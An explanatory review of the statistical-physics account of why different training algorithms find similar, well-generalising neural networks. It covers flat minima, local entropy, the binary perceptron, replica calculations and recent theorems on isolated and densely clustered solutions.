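# Flat minima and high-entropy regions of weight space: do they explain why different training algorithms find similar networks?

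## What does the explanation claim?

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. Training algorithms work in quite different ways, yet the networks they produce often do about equally well on examples outside the training set. Since 2015, a group of statistical physicists has developed a geometric explanation, in which good weight settings cluster in wide, dense regions and different algorithms end up there because those regions are the easiest to reach. The explanation builds on the older idea that a network does better on new data if it still fits its training data after moderate changes to its weights. Researchers call such a weight setting a flat minimum.

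### Weight space, loss and solutions

A network with $N$ weights is a point in an $N$-dimensional space called weight space, with one coordinate for each weight. Two networks with the same architecture (the same arrangement of units and connections) are two points in this space, so we can measure the distance between them.

Training works through a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as

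$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the weight setting, $n$ the number of training examples, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ the correct answer to it, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's answer, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. If the loss is a height above each point of weight space, the result is a landscape, with a valley wherever a weight setting fits well. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the downhill direction from a small random batch of examples, takes a short step that way, and repeats.

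A solution is a weight setting with zero or nearly zero training error. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit the training data. They therefore have an enormous number of solutions, and the training data give no reason to prefer one over another. To be useful, a solution must also generalise, which is to give right answers on new examples of the same kind.

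A model that fits its training data perfectly can still do poorly on new data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained two models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. One was ResNet-18, a neural network with 269,722 weights, and the other was a linear model with 298,369. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but on new images the neural network was right 92% of the time and the linear model 49%.

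Neural networks can also fit their training data and generalise badly. Huang and colleagues found such networks by "poisoning" the loss with a term that rewards wrong answers on a further set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary and poisoned training started from the same weights in the same architecture, and both reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was 97.1% for the ordinary network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. On a toy problem with spiral-shaped data, the researchers found bad solutions close to every point that SGD passed through on its way to a good one.

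So ordinary training avoids bad solutions that lie all around it, and the choice of algorithm seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier, VGG13, with eleven gradient-based methods and two others. The thirteen included L-BFGS, which uses estimates of the landscape's curvature, and ProxProp, which picks its search directions by solving least-squares problems. All of them generalised far better than the linear model. The team concluded that much of the effect comes from the geometry of the loss, rather than from the choice of optimizer alone. The comparison is loose, since the linear model's 49% is a low bar and the optimizers did differ among themselves. It shows that they all tend to avoid bad solutions, but not that they perform equally well. An algorithm's tendency to pick some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called its implicit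 bias, and the puzzle is why such different algorithms have such similar biases.

### Four links

The physicists' explanation starts from a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, the binary perceptron, which is a single-layer network whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026) set out the argument in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*. A typical solution of this model, meaning one drawn uniformly at random from all its solutions, is isolated, with no other solution near it. Algorithms that search by small local changes should therefore fail, yet several succeed. The proposed answer is that rare clusters of solutions also exist, that a large class of algorithms tends to end up in them, and that clustered solutions generalise well. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016) reported in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*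 that efficient algorithms for networks of this kind find solutions in dense regions whenever such regions exist, and fail otherwise.

Carried over to neural networks in general, the explanation has four links:

1. Dense regions of solutions exist. In some parts of weight space, a solution has a vast number of other solutions around it.
2. Unlike algorithms are drawn to those regions, including algorithms that nobody designed to look for them.
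3. The networks in those regions generalise, and do so better than solutions elsewhere.
4. The solutions that different algorithms find are therefore near one another.

Any of these claims could be false while the others hold. Dense regions might exist but attract no algorithm, or they might attract every algorithm but contain networks no better than the rest. Extending the explanation to ordinary networks is also a conjecture. The 2016 paper tested only networks with one or two layers, and nearly all of its analysis concerns binary weights. Baldassi and colleagues inferred that conventional networks should behave similarly because their results depended only weakly on the number of bits of precision per weight.

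### Flat minima

The idea that a wide valley is a good place to end up goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and roughly constant, and their reason for valuing it was precision. At a sharp minimum one has to write every weight down to many digits or lose the fit, whereas at a flat one rough values will do. Around a setting of $L$ weights they drew a box whose sides show how far the weights can move before the network's outputs change noticeably. If weight $i$ can move by $\Delta_i$ in either direction, the box has volume

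$$V=2^{L}\prod_{i=1}^{L}\Delta_i,$$

and describing the weights takes about $-\sum_i\log_2\Delta_i$ bits, up to a constant. Doubling every $\Delta_i$ saves one bit per weight and multiplies the volume by $2^L$.

Two arguments then connect the box to generalisation. The minimum description length principle favours the hypothesis that takes the fewest bits to describe, because simple hypotheses overfit less. Bayesian statistics favours regions that contain more probability, and a wide region of low error contains more than a narrow one.

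Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the idea with an algorithm that adds a penalty to the loss to enlarge the box. In one task, noise in the data meant that no classifier could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained with the new algorithm on 200 points came within 0.25 percentage points of that floor. Ten trained with standard backpropagation, the usual way of computing the downhill direction, missed it by between 1.10 and 1.37 points because they went on to learn the outliers. The problem is tiny by modern standards. The result is also awkward for the present explanation, because ordinary training missed the flat solutions and it took a purpose-built algorithm to reach them. The claim that ordinary algorithms find flat regions on their own came later. According to Huang and colleagues, it gained ground when Keskar and colleagues found that SGD with large batches ends in sharper minima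 than SGD with small ones, and that the sharper minima generalise worse.

Researchers now measure flatness mainly by curvature or by the effect of random noise. Curvature comes from the Hessian, $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so for a small displacement $\delta$

$$L(\theta^*+\delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta .$$

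Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a step of length $s$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$. With $\lambda=100$, a step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, but with $\lambda=0.01$ the same step adds only 0.00005. By this definition, a minimum is flat if the eigenvalues are small. According to Huang and Deng, trained networks have a few large eigenvalues and a broad bulk close to zero, so they are steep in a few directions and nearly level in most. A known weakness of curvature as a measure of flatness is that, in many networks, rescaling the weights can change it at will without changing the function.

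The noise measure is blunter. One disturbs the weights at random and records how much the training error rises on average. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, call this rise the local energy and define it as

$$\delta E(w,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[E(w+\sigma z\odot w)\big]-E(w).$$

Here $E$ is the training error, $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so each weight changes in proportion to its size. At $\sigma=0.1$ a typical weight moves by about a tenth of its value. For very small noise, the average rise in the loss depends only on the Hessian, so the two measures identify the same minima as flat. For larger noise they can differ, because the Hessian describes the loss only close to the minimum and larger noise can move the weights beyond that region. Pittorino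 and colleagues therefore computed the rise over a range of $\sigma$.

### Local entropy

A flat minimum is a point where the error stays low nearby. The physicists' dense regions call for a different quantity, a count of the other solutions in the neighbourhood. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, introduced it under the name of local entropy. For binary weights, let $d$ be the fraction of weights in which two networks differ, and let $\mathcal N(w,d)$ be the number of solutions at distance $d$ from a weight setting $w$. The local entropy is

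$$S(w,d)=\frac1N\ln\mathcal N(w,d).$$

The logarithm is there because the counts are astronomical, and dividing by $N$ gives a figure per weight that one can compare across networks of different sizes. There is a ceiling, which the local entropy would reach if every setting at that distance were a solution. Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, gives it as

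$$S_{\max}(d)=-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d).$$

In a network of 10,000 binary weights, about $10^{1410}$ settings differ from a given one in exactly 1,000 places ($d=0.1$), which corresponds to a maximum local entropy of 0.325. If the local entropy there is 0.300, about $10^{1303}$ of these settings are solutions. The region is dense by ordinary standards, but only about one setting in $10^{107}$ is a solution, so changing 1,000 weights at random would almost never produce one.

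The example shows how local entropy differs from the noise measure, local energy. Pittorino and colleagues describe local entropy as measuring the size of the lowest valleys in a region, and local energy as measuring the region's average height. Rugged ground with many deep, narrow channels would therefore have high local entropy but also high local energy. They conjectured that the two measures would nonetheless agree unless the landscape is very rough, and found that they did in the networks they examined. Solutions can't be counted when weights are continuous, so they used the fraction of the volume of a ball around $w$ in which the training error is no higher than at $w$. The logarithm of that fraction, divided by the number of weights, is at most zero. As the ball's radius grows, this value drops fast around a sharp minimum and stays close to zero for a while around a flat one.

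Much of the theory's appeal rests on how strongly volume depends on width in many dimensions. The volume of a ball in $N$ dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power $N$. If $N$ is 10,000 and one ball has a radius 1% larger than another, the ratio of their volumes is $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$. Two valleys that look equally wide in a picture can therefore differ this much in volume.

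Huang and colleagues measured this for real networks. They defined a basin as all the points around a minimum where the loss stays under 0.1, and estimated its volume from the distance to the edge in 3,000 random directions. According to a post about the work published by Comet, in networks trained on house numbers, basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than basins around bad ones. In a network of 270,000 weights, a basin only 9% wider in every direction produces a gap that size. The exact number is unreliable because the few longest directions in the sample dominate such an estimate, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. A larger volume also makes an algorithm more likely to reach a basin only to the extent that the algorithm resembles a random search, and gradient descent may or may not resemble one.

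### Two senses of "high entropy"

Entropy is the logarithm of a count or a volume, but the phrase "high-entropy region" doesn't specify which count or volume. It can mean that a solution has very many other solutions nearby, or that a region or class of networks contains most of the solutions overall. These claims are independent, but papers use the same words for both.

Suppose a network of 10,000 binary weights has $10^{1500}$ solutions, and $10^{1000}$ of them are packed closely together in one cluster. Local entropy inside the cluster is high, but the cluster holds only one in every $10^{500}$ solutions, so a solution drawn at random would almost certainly lie outside it. The physicists describe this situation. Zecchina and Perrupato stress that, even where learning is easy, isolated solutions that generalise poorly vastly outnumber the ones in dense regions.

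The rival view, the volume hypothesis, says that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define it this way in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* and note that others use the name differently. Fan and colleagues, for example, use it for the claim that gradient descent favours minima with large volumes. Yang and colleagues call the finding that good networks dominate at low loss a "high-entropy advantage", which is confusing because the finding doesn't concern how tightly solutions pack together. Good networks could fill most of the volume with a few huge basins or with many small ones, and Fan and colleagues likewise note that individual minima can be small if there are enough of them with similar test performance.

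An experiment could distinguish the volume hypothesis from the dense-region account by drawing weight settings at random until one fits the training data, then testing it on new examples. If the volume hypothesis is right, it should do about as well as a trained network. But if the dense-region account is right, it should do worse, because it will be a typical solution, and Baldassi and colleagues found in 2015 that typical solutions of the binary perceptron generalise worse than those in dense regions.

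The two pictures also explain the agreement between algorithms differently. If good networks fill nearly all the volume, almost any procedure that reaches low loss will find one, so the agreement needs no further explanation in terms of the algorithms. If good networks are a vanishingly small minority, some feature of the algorithms must steer them there, and the explanation has to identify that feature. Below, "dense region" refers to the local sense and "volume hypothesis" to the global one.

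### Three meanings of "similar"

Networks from different training runs can be similar in their weights, in the ground between them, or in what they do.

Two networks have similar weights if the distance between them in weight space is short compared with a reference distance. For binary weights, the natural reference is the distance between two settings chosen at random. With 10,000 weights, each has an even chance of differing, so two random settings differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times\tfrac14}=50$. If two trained networks differ in 4,500 places, they are ten standard deviations closer than chance, which is overwhelming evidence that the runs have something in common. But they still disagree on 45% of their weights, so networks can be much closer than chance without being close. With continuous weights, two random directions in 10,000 dimensions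 are almost exactly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically within about 0.01 of zero.

Two networks can also be similar in that a path of low loss joins them, which researchers call mode connectivity. The barrier is the largest rise in loss or error along the path. If the path is a straight line, the networks are linearly mode connected. This condition is stricter because a curved path can go around regions of high loss. Connected networks can be far apart and differ in other ways. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), curved low-loss paths can connect even dissimilar minima.

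Similar behaviour means that the networks give the same answers to the same inputs, errors included. This is stricter than equal accuracy, because two networks can each be right 90% of the time and fail on different examples. It is also the only one of the three meanings that applies to networks of different architectures, which have no weight space in common. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) treated each network as a point in a space of predictions. They found that networks with different architectures, optimizers and starting weights lay on the same low-dimensional surface.

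Two networks can behave identically and still have very different weights. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer moves a network to a distant point in weight space without changing its function, a property called permutation symmetry. Similar behaviour is therefore not evidence of nearby weights, so the fourth link of the explanation, which is about nearby weights, needs its own evidence.

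The "therefore" in that link also does not follow from the other three. They allow for many dense regions far from one another, with different runs ending in different ones. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that even SGD runs from a single starting point end at several distinct places of low loss. Networks in the same region are not necessarily close to each other either. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and two random points in a ball of radius $r$ are about $1.4r$ apart.

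Some theory supports the idea that different algorithms find solutions near each other. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) reports that in the binary perceptron, the distance between solutions shrinks rapidly as their margin grows. The margin is how far the training examples lie on the correct side of the network's decision boundary. If algorithms favour solutions with large margins, their results should be closer together than typical solutions are. The evidence from trained networks is more mixed. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a version of L-BFGS and reports that the SGD solutions cluster compactly around one centre, while the L-BFGS solutions form a wider shell around another. The two centres are fairly close, but the two sets of solutions stay distinct.

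## Do dense regions of solutions exist?

In networks with binary weights, dense regions of solutions almost certainly exist. A 2015 calculation found them at every constraint density $\alpha$ (the number of training examples divided by the number of weights) for which solutions exist, and experiments agree. Mathematicians have since proved some of this. Simple networks with continuous weights also have dense regions, but algorithms seem to depend on them less than in binary networks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from very simple models, especially the binary perceptron.

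### The binary perceptron

A binary perceptron multiplies each of its $N$ input numbers by a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum:

$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot\xi),\qquad w\in\{-1,+1\}^N .$$

Here $\xi$ is the input and $w$ is the list of weights. There are $2^N$ weight settings, and each training example rules out those that give the wrong sign for it. Theorists draw the inputs at random, which makes the model solvable, and choose the correct answers in one of two ways.

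With random labels, each correct answer is the result of a coin flip. There is no rule to learn, and the only question is how many examples the network can memorise. In the teacher setting, a second binary perceptron with hidden weights $w^T$ supplies the answers. A solution can then be right or wrong about new inputs, and its error rate depends only on how far it agrees with the teacher:

$$p_e=\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{w\cdot w^T}{N}\right).$$

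A student that differs from its teacher in 5% of the weights has $w\cdot w^T/N=0.9$, and it gets about 14% of new inputs wrong.

With random labels, each example rules out half of the weight settings, so a network with $N$ binary weights and $\alpha N$ examples has $2^{N(1-\alpha)}$ solutions on average. This average stays above one until $\alpha=1$, but the true limit is about 0.833. A network of 10,000 binary weights can therefore almost certainly memorise 8,000 random examples but almost certainly not 8,600. With continuous weights the limit would be about 20,000 examples. The average is misleading because a few data sets have so many solutions that they pull it far above the typical number. According to *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026), theorists expect the typical number to be exponentially smaller than the average at every $\alpha$.

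In the teacher setting there is always at least one solution, the teacher itself. Baldassi and colleagues report that exponentially many other weight settings also fit the data below a threshold of $\alpha\approx1.245$, and that only the teacher fits above it.

### Why a typical solution has no neighbours

Krauth and Mézard obtained the figure of 0.833 in 1989 with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The number of solutions, $Z$, varies enormously between data sets, so the average of $\ln Z$ describes an ordinary data set much better than the average of $Z$ does. Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, and the replica method gets around this with the identity

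$$\langle \ln Z\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle-1}{n}.$$

For a whole number $n$, $Z^n$ counts the ways of picking $n$ solutions (the "replicas") to the same data, and this count can be averaged. The physicist then treats the formula for the average as valid for every $n$ and lets $n$ shrink to zero, a step with no general justification. The method also needs an assumption about how similar the $n$ solutions are to one another. The simplest is replica symmetry, which assumes that every pair agrees to the same extent. If the calculation then gives an impossible result, such as a negative entropy for something countable, the assumption was wrong. The method has an excellent record, but it does not prove its results.

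In the binary perceptron, solutions run out at $\alpha=0.833$, where their entropy reaches zero. According to Malatesta, two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights at that point.

Huang and Kabashima (2014) used the replica method to count the solutions around a typical one. Malatesta sets out the result. Let $\phi(d)$ be the average local entropy at distance $d$ from a typical solution, where $d$ is the fraction of weights that differ. At $d=0$ it is zero, because the only solution to count is the starting one. Close to $d=0$ its slope is

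$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial d}\approx\alpha\,C\,d^{-1/2},\qquad C<0 .$$

The slope is negative and becomes infinitely steep as $d$ approaches zero, so the curve drops below zero as soon as $d$ is positive, however small $\alpha$ is. A negative local entropy means that there are no solutions at that distance. The curve returns to zero only at some distance $d_{\min}>0$, so getting from a typical solution to the nearest other solution requires changing a fixed fraction of all the weights at once.

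A rough calculation shows why a typical solution has no other solution one weight change away. Take a teacher with 10,001 weights and 5,000 training examples, where every weight and input is $+1$ or $-1$. The teacher's sum on each example adds up 10,001 random signs, so its typical size is about 100, but on about 80 of the examples it will be exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Changing one weight moves every sum by 2, up or down with equal probability, so each of those 80 examples has an even chance of being misclassified. The changed network is a solution only if all 80 are still classified correctly, which has a probability of $2^{-80}$, or about $10^{-24}$. With only 10,001 weights to change, the teacher almost certainly has no such neighbour. The same applies to other typical solutions, because Baldassi and colleagues found that the teacher differs from them only in its generalisation error.

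Changing more weights at once doesn't help until the number changed is very large. If $k$ weights change, the sums move by an amount of order $\sqrt k$, and the number of examples at risk of misclassification grows like $\sqrt{Nk}$. The probability that all of them stay correctly classified falls like $e^{-c\sqrt{Nk}}$ for some constant $c$. There are at most $(eN/k)^k$ ways to choose the $k$ weights, which is too few to offset this small probability while $k$ is a small fraction of $N$.

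With this geometry, learning should be hard. Zecchina and Perrupato compare the landscape to a golf course with point-like holes far apart. It also has exponentially many local minima, where standard search methods get stuck. Gong and Li report that the best known algorithms do fail on other puzzles with isolated solutions.

In the binary perceptron they do. Baldassi and colleagues list four heuristic algorithms that learn random labels up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in a time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem. Starting from a solution found by one of these algorithms, they changed single weights at random and kept only the changes that led to another solution. The walk travelled a distance of order $N$, which would be impossible from an isolated solution.

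### Weighting each solution by its neighbours

A uniform draw from all solutions practically never hits such a solution. Baldassi and colleagues therefore changed the draw. They gave each solution $w$ a weight of $\mathcal N(w,d)^y$, where $\mathcal N(w,d)$ is the number of other solutions at distance $d$ and $y$ is a number they could vary. The quantity to compute is

$$\mathcal F(d,y)=-\frac{1}{Ny}\ln\sum_{w}\mathcal N(w,d)^y ,$$

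where the sum runs over all solutions and one then averages over data sets. Physicists call this a large-deviation calculation because it describes cases that a fair draw would almost never produce.

Suppose a network has $10^{1500}$ sparse solutions, each with $10^{100}$ others at distance $d$, and $10^{1000}$ solutions in a dense cluster, each with $10^{800}$ others at that distance. If we draw a solution with probability proportional to its number of neighbors at distance $d$ raised to the power $y$, the sparse group has a total weight of $10^{1500+100y}$ and the cluster has $10^{1000+800y}$. At $y=0$ every solution is equally likely, so the draw almost certainly comes from the sparse group. At $y=0.5$ the sparse group still has more weight, $10^{1550}$ against $10^{1400}$. At $y=1$ the cluster has more, $10^{1800}$ against $10^{1600}$, so the draw almost certainly comes from the cluster.

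Once $\mathcal F$ is known from the replica method, two entropies follow from it:

$$S_I=-\frac{\partial (y\mathcal F)}{\partial y},\qquad S_E=-y\,(\mathcal F+S_I).$$

$S_I$ is the average local entropy around the solutions that the draw favours. $S_E$, the external entropy, is the logarithm of the number of those solutions, divided by the number of weights. As $y$ increases, the draw favours fewer solutions, in denser neighbourhoods, until $S_E$ reaches zero. Beyond that point there would be fewer than one favoured solution, which is impossible. Baldassi and colleagues therefore used the value of $y$ at which $S_E=0$ and plotted $S_I$ against distance.

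They found dense clusters at every $\alpha$ below 0.833. The dense cores shrink as $\alpha$ rises and disappear at that value. Near $d=0$ the local entropy is positive and almost equal to its ceiling, and at larger distances it falls to the value for typical solutions. The favoured solutions are extremely rare, since their number grows more slowly than exponentially in $N$.

In the teacher setting, solutions in the dense cores have a much lower predicted error than typical ones. This predicted error closely matches the measured error of solutions found by SBPI, one of the four heuristic algorithms, in networks with 10,001 weights. Averaging over all solutions gives an even lower error, so typical solutions are poor individually but their errors partly cancel.

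With random labels and $\alpha$ up to about 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance, so the number of solutions keeps growing as one moves outwards from a dense core. Above 0.77, the local entropy falls over some range of distances. Baldassi and colleagues suggest that the cores belong to one huge connected structure below this threshold, and that the structure breaks into isolated pieces above it. In the teacher setting, the corresponding threshold is about 1.1.

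The break-up is the least secure part of the result because it begins where the calculation becomes inconsistent. There, any of the exponentially many solutions around a favoured one could itself be favoured, but the choice of $y$ allows only a sub-exponential number of favoured solutions. So replica symmetry certainly fails at 0.77, but the break-up is an interpretation of that failure. The dense cores at lower densities are more secure, because a slightly simplified model, analysed without assuming replica symmetry, gave almost the same curves.

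Baldassi and colleagues also trained a multilayer network with binary weights on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The smallest version that fitted all of them misclassified 2.4% of new digits, and larger ones got down to 1.25%. Along a random walk through solutions from the trained network, the density of solutions fell and the error on new digits rose, so training had put the network in an unusually dense region. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extends the calculation to single-layer networks whose weights can take several values but cannot change sign. In these networks too, most solutions are isolated, but dense regions exist.

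### High-margin solutions form the cores

The weighted draw locates the dense regions but doesn't explain what holds them together. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, a 2021 paper by several of the same physicists, traces them to solutions with a large margin. A solution has margin $\kappa$ if, for every training example $\xi^\mu$ with correct answer $y^\mu$,

$$\frac{y^\mu\,(w\cdot\xi^\mu)}{\sqrt N}\ \ge\ \kappa .$$

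In a network of 10,001 weights, a margin of 0.4 means that every sum is on the correct side of zero by at least 40. Changing 20 weights moves a sum by at most 40, and since the sums are odd numbers, none of them can reach zero. Changing any 20 weights therefore still leaves a solution, so there are about $4\times10^{61}$ solutions within 20 changes. The teacher in the earlier example almost certainly had no other solution within one change.

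This guarantee covers only about $\kappa\sqrt N/2$ changes, a vanishing share of the weights in a large network. To see further out, the 2021 paper uses the replica method again. It takes a typical solution from among those with margin $\tilde\kappa$ and counts the solutions of any margin around it. The results at $\alpha=0.5$ change with the margin as follows:

| Margin $\tilde\kappa$ of the central solution | Solutions around it |
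|---|---|
| 0 | None nearby |
| Up to about 0.03 | A small dense ball, then an empty shell |
| About 0.03 to 0.04 | A dense ball, then a shell with fewer solutions |
| Above about 0.04, up to the maximum of about 0.418 | Numbers rise steadily out to large distances |

Local entropy is highest around solutions with the largest possible margin. These solutions are exponentially rare and isolated from each other, but solutions with smaller margins fill the space between them and connect them into large dense regions.

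To check the calculation, the physicists used focusing belief propagation, an algorithm designed to find dense regions. In networks of 2,001 weights, the solutions it found had local entropy only slightly above the value calculated for maximum-margin solutions. The densest regions of weight space therefore seem to lie close to the maximum-margin solutions.

The margin method also gives a simpler estimate of where the dense regions break up. As $\alpha$ rises, the largest possible margin shrinks. At $\alpha\approx0.73$, the local entropy around a typical maximum-margin solution stops rising steadily with distance. This estimate is lower than 0.77 mainly because the method covers only typical maximum-margin solutions, whereas the weighted draw searches all solutions for those with dense surroundings. One of the four heuristic algorithms reaches about 0.75, so 0.73 can't be a strict limit on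 learning, but 0.77 is still compatible with all four.

### Adding weights until dense regions appear

In the perceptron, the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so one lowers $\alpha$ by removing training examples. Engineers usually keep the data and make the network bigger. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a two-layer model that allows this:

$$h=\operatorname{sign}(F\xi),\qquad \hat y=\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot h).$$

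The input $\xi$ has $D$ numbers. The first layer multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $F$ and keeps only the signs of the results, giving a list $h$ of $N$ features. Training adjusts only the $N$ binary weights $w$ of the second layer. The labels come from a binary teacher that acts directly on $\xi$. With the data fixed, one can increase $N$ and see how the solutions change.

When $N$ is too small, no weight setting fits the data. As $N$ grows, solutions appear, but the typical ones are isolated and the rare clusters are disconnected from one another. At still larger $N$, the clusters around high-margin solutions merge into one large connected region. Physicists call this the local-entropy transition. In experiments, every algorithm tested failed to fit the data before this transition, even where solutions existed.

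The model is a good test of the theory because solutions can exist in it without forming a large dense region. Adding weights helps the algorithms only once there are enough to create such a region, which may explain why overparameterized networks are easy to train. But the locations of the transitions come from replica calculations, and only the algorithms people have tried are known to fail without the region. The model also has only one trained layer, with binary weights.

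### The theorems

The value of 0.833 for random labels has now been proved. Ding and Sun showed that solutions exist below it, Brice Huang showed that none exist above it, and in 2026 Shmalo verified the numerical conditions that both proofs depended on.

Isolation took longer to prove. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, first proved that typical solutions are isolated in the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires the sum on each example to be close to zero. This model is easier to analyze because reversing every weight of a solution gives another solution. The question remained open for the original perceptron until October 2026, when Gong and Li proved isolation for both models at every density. For each $\alpha>0$ there are positive constants $\delta$ and $c$ such that, with probability at least $1-e^{-c\sqrt N}$, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have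 no other solution within $\delta N$ weight changes.

The obstacle was that the fraction of non-isolated solutions has the total number of solutions, $Z$, in its denominator, and nobody could control how much $Z$ fluctuates. Gong and Li avoided this problem with an idea from the AI model GPT-6. They let the number of training examples be random, with a Poisson distribution, which makes the different kinds of constraint independent of one another. Each constraint can only remove solutions, so a standard inequality then lets them treat $Z$ separately from the event that two neighbouring weight settings are both solutions.

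Their argument also proves that solutions with exponentially many others within $\delta N$ changes make up an exponentially small fraction of the total, but it does not prove that such dense regions exist.

The strongest existence result that Gong and Li describe is from Abbe, Li and Sly, who proved in 2022 that at low constraint densities there is a cluster of solutions that one can cross by changing one weight at a time. The cluster is almost as wide as weight space allows, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. The result supports the physicists' picture, but a wide, connected cluster need not be dense, so the proof doesn't establish the near-maximum local entropy that the 2015 calculation gives.

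The proofs about algorithms also stop at low densities. An algorithm by Kim and Roche provably works below $\alpha=0.005$, and a more recent one by Li, Schramm and Zhou works up to 0.1. For random labels, the main values of $\alpha$ therefore have very different kinds of support:

| $\alpha$ | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm works below this density | Theorem |
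| 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm works up to this density | Theorem |
| 0.69–0.75 | The four heuristic algorithms reach their limits | Experiments |
| 0.73 | Dense regions break up, by the margin method | Replica calculation |
| 0.77 | Dense regions break up, by the weighted draw | Replica calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Theorem |

Algorithms might still succeed by finding unusual isolated solutions. A broad class of algorithms is stable, meaning that a tiny random change to the data changes only a vanishing fraction of the output. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no stable algorithm finds isolated solutions with probability above about 0.842 in large networks. It also proves that if a stable algorithm almost always finds a solution, the probability that this solution is isolated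 goes to zero.

This is because a stable algorithm gives almost the same output when the data change slightly. For it to find an isolated solution both times, there must be exactly one solution near that output before and after the change. Gong and colleagues proved that the number of solutions there can't reliably be one after the change.

Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable, so its solutions almost always come from the non-isolated minority. Gong and colleagues expect the same of newer algorithms, but they haven't proved that these algorithms are stable. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) makes a similar argument about online algorithms, which receive the data piece by piece and cannot revise earlier choices.

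### The overlap gap property

These theorems explain which solutions algorithms find, but not when algorithms fail altogether. The main tool for that question is the overlap gap property. The overlap of two weight settings, $w\cdot w'/N=1-2d$, is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two of its solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between.

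Suppose any two solutions, even to different data sets, agree on either more than 95% or less than 80% of their weights. Now suppose we replace the examples in a data set one at a time until it is unrelated to the original. A stable algorithm's output changes only a little with each replacement. Its final solution should be unrelated to its first, so the two should agree on less than 80% of their weights. But because each change is small, the agreement with the first solution must at some point fall between 80% and 95%, which is impossible for two solutions. The algorithm must therefore fail to find a solution at some step.

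Isolated solutions have such a gap, and if they were the only solutions, stable algorithms would fail at every density. The gap rules out stable algorithms only if it holds for all solutions, including rare ones, and dense clusters contain pairs of solutions at the intermediate distances. A tiny minority of solutions can therefore determine whether a problem is easy.

Zecchina and Perrupato report a conjecture that learning becomes hard when the dense regions break up, at $\alpha\approx0.77$, and stays hard up to 0.833, even though exponentially many solutions exist. Nobody has proved this, though Gamarnik, Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu have proved limits on stable algorithms in the symmetric model. For the original perceptron, Gong and Li list as an open question whether algorithms fail where the rare connected structures disappear.

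### Continuous weights

Ordinary neural networks have continuous weights, which make the perceptron a much easier problem. If the margin is zero or positive, the solutions form a single convex region, so the straight path between any two of them stays inside it. To get a harder problem, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023), in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, studied a perceptron with a negative margin. A negative margin lets each example lie on the wrong side of the boundary by up to a fixed amount. The solutions then don't form a convex region, and they can split into separate pieces.

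Some results from the binary case also hold here. Solutions with larger margins again have higher local entropy, and the maximum-margin ones have the highest at short distances. Networks of 1,000 weights trained with SGD at a margin of $-0.5$ and $\alpha=3$ had local entropy that closely matched the replica calculation. At this margin, local entropy also has a transition at $\alpha\approx4.2$. Below it, the shortest path between two SGD solutions has almost no errors. At about that density, a high error barrier appears between them.

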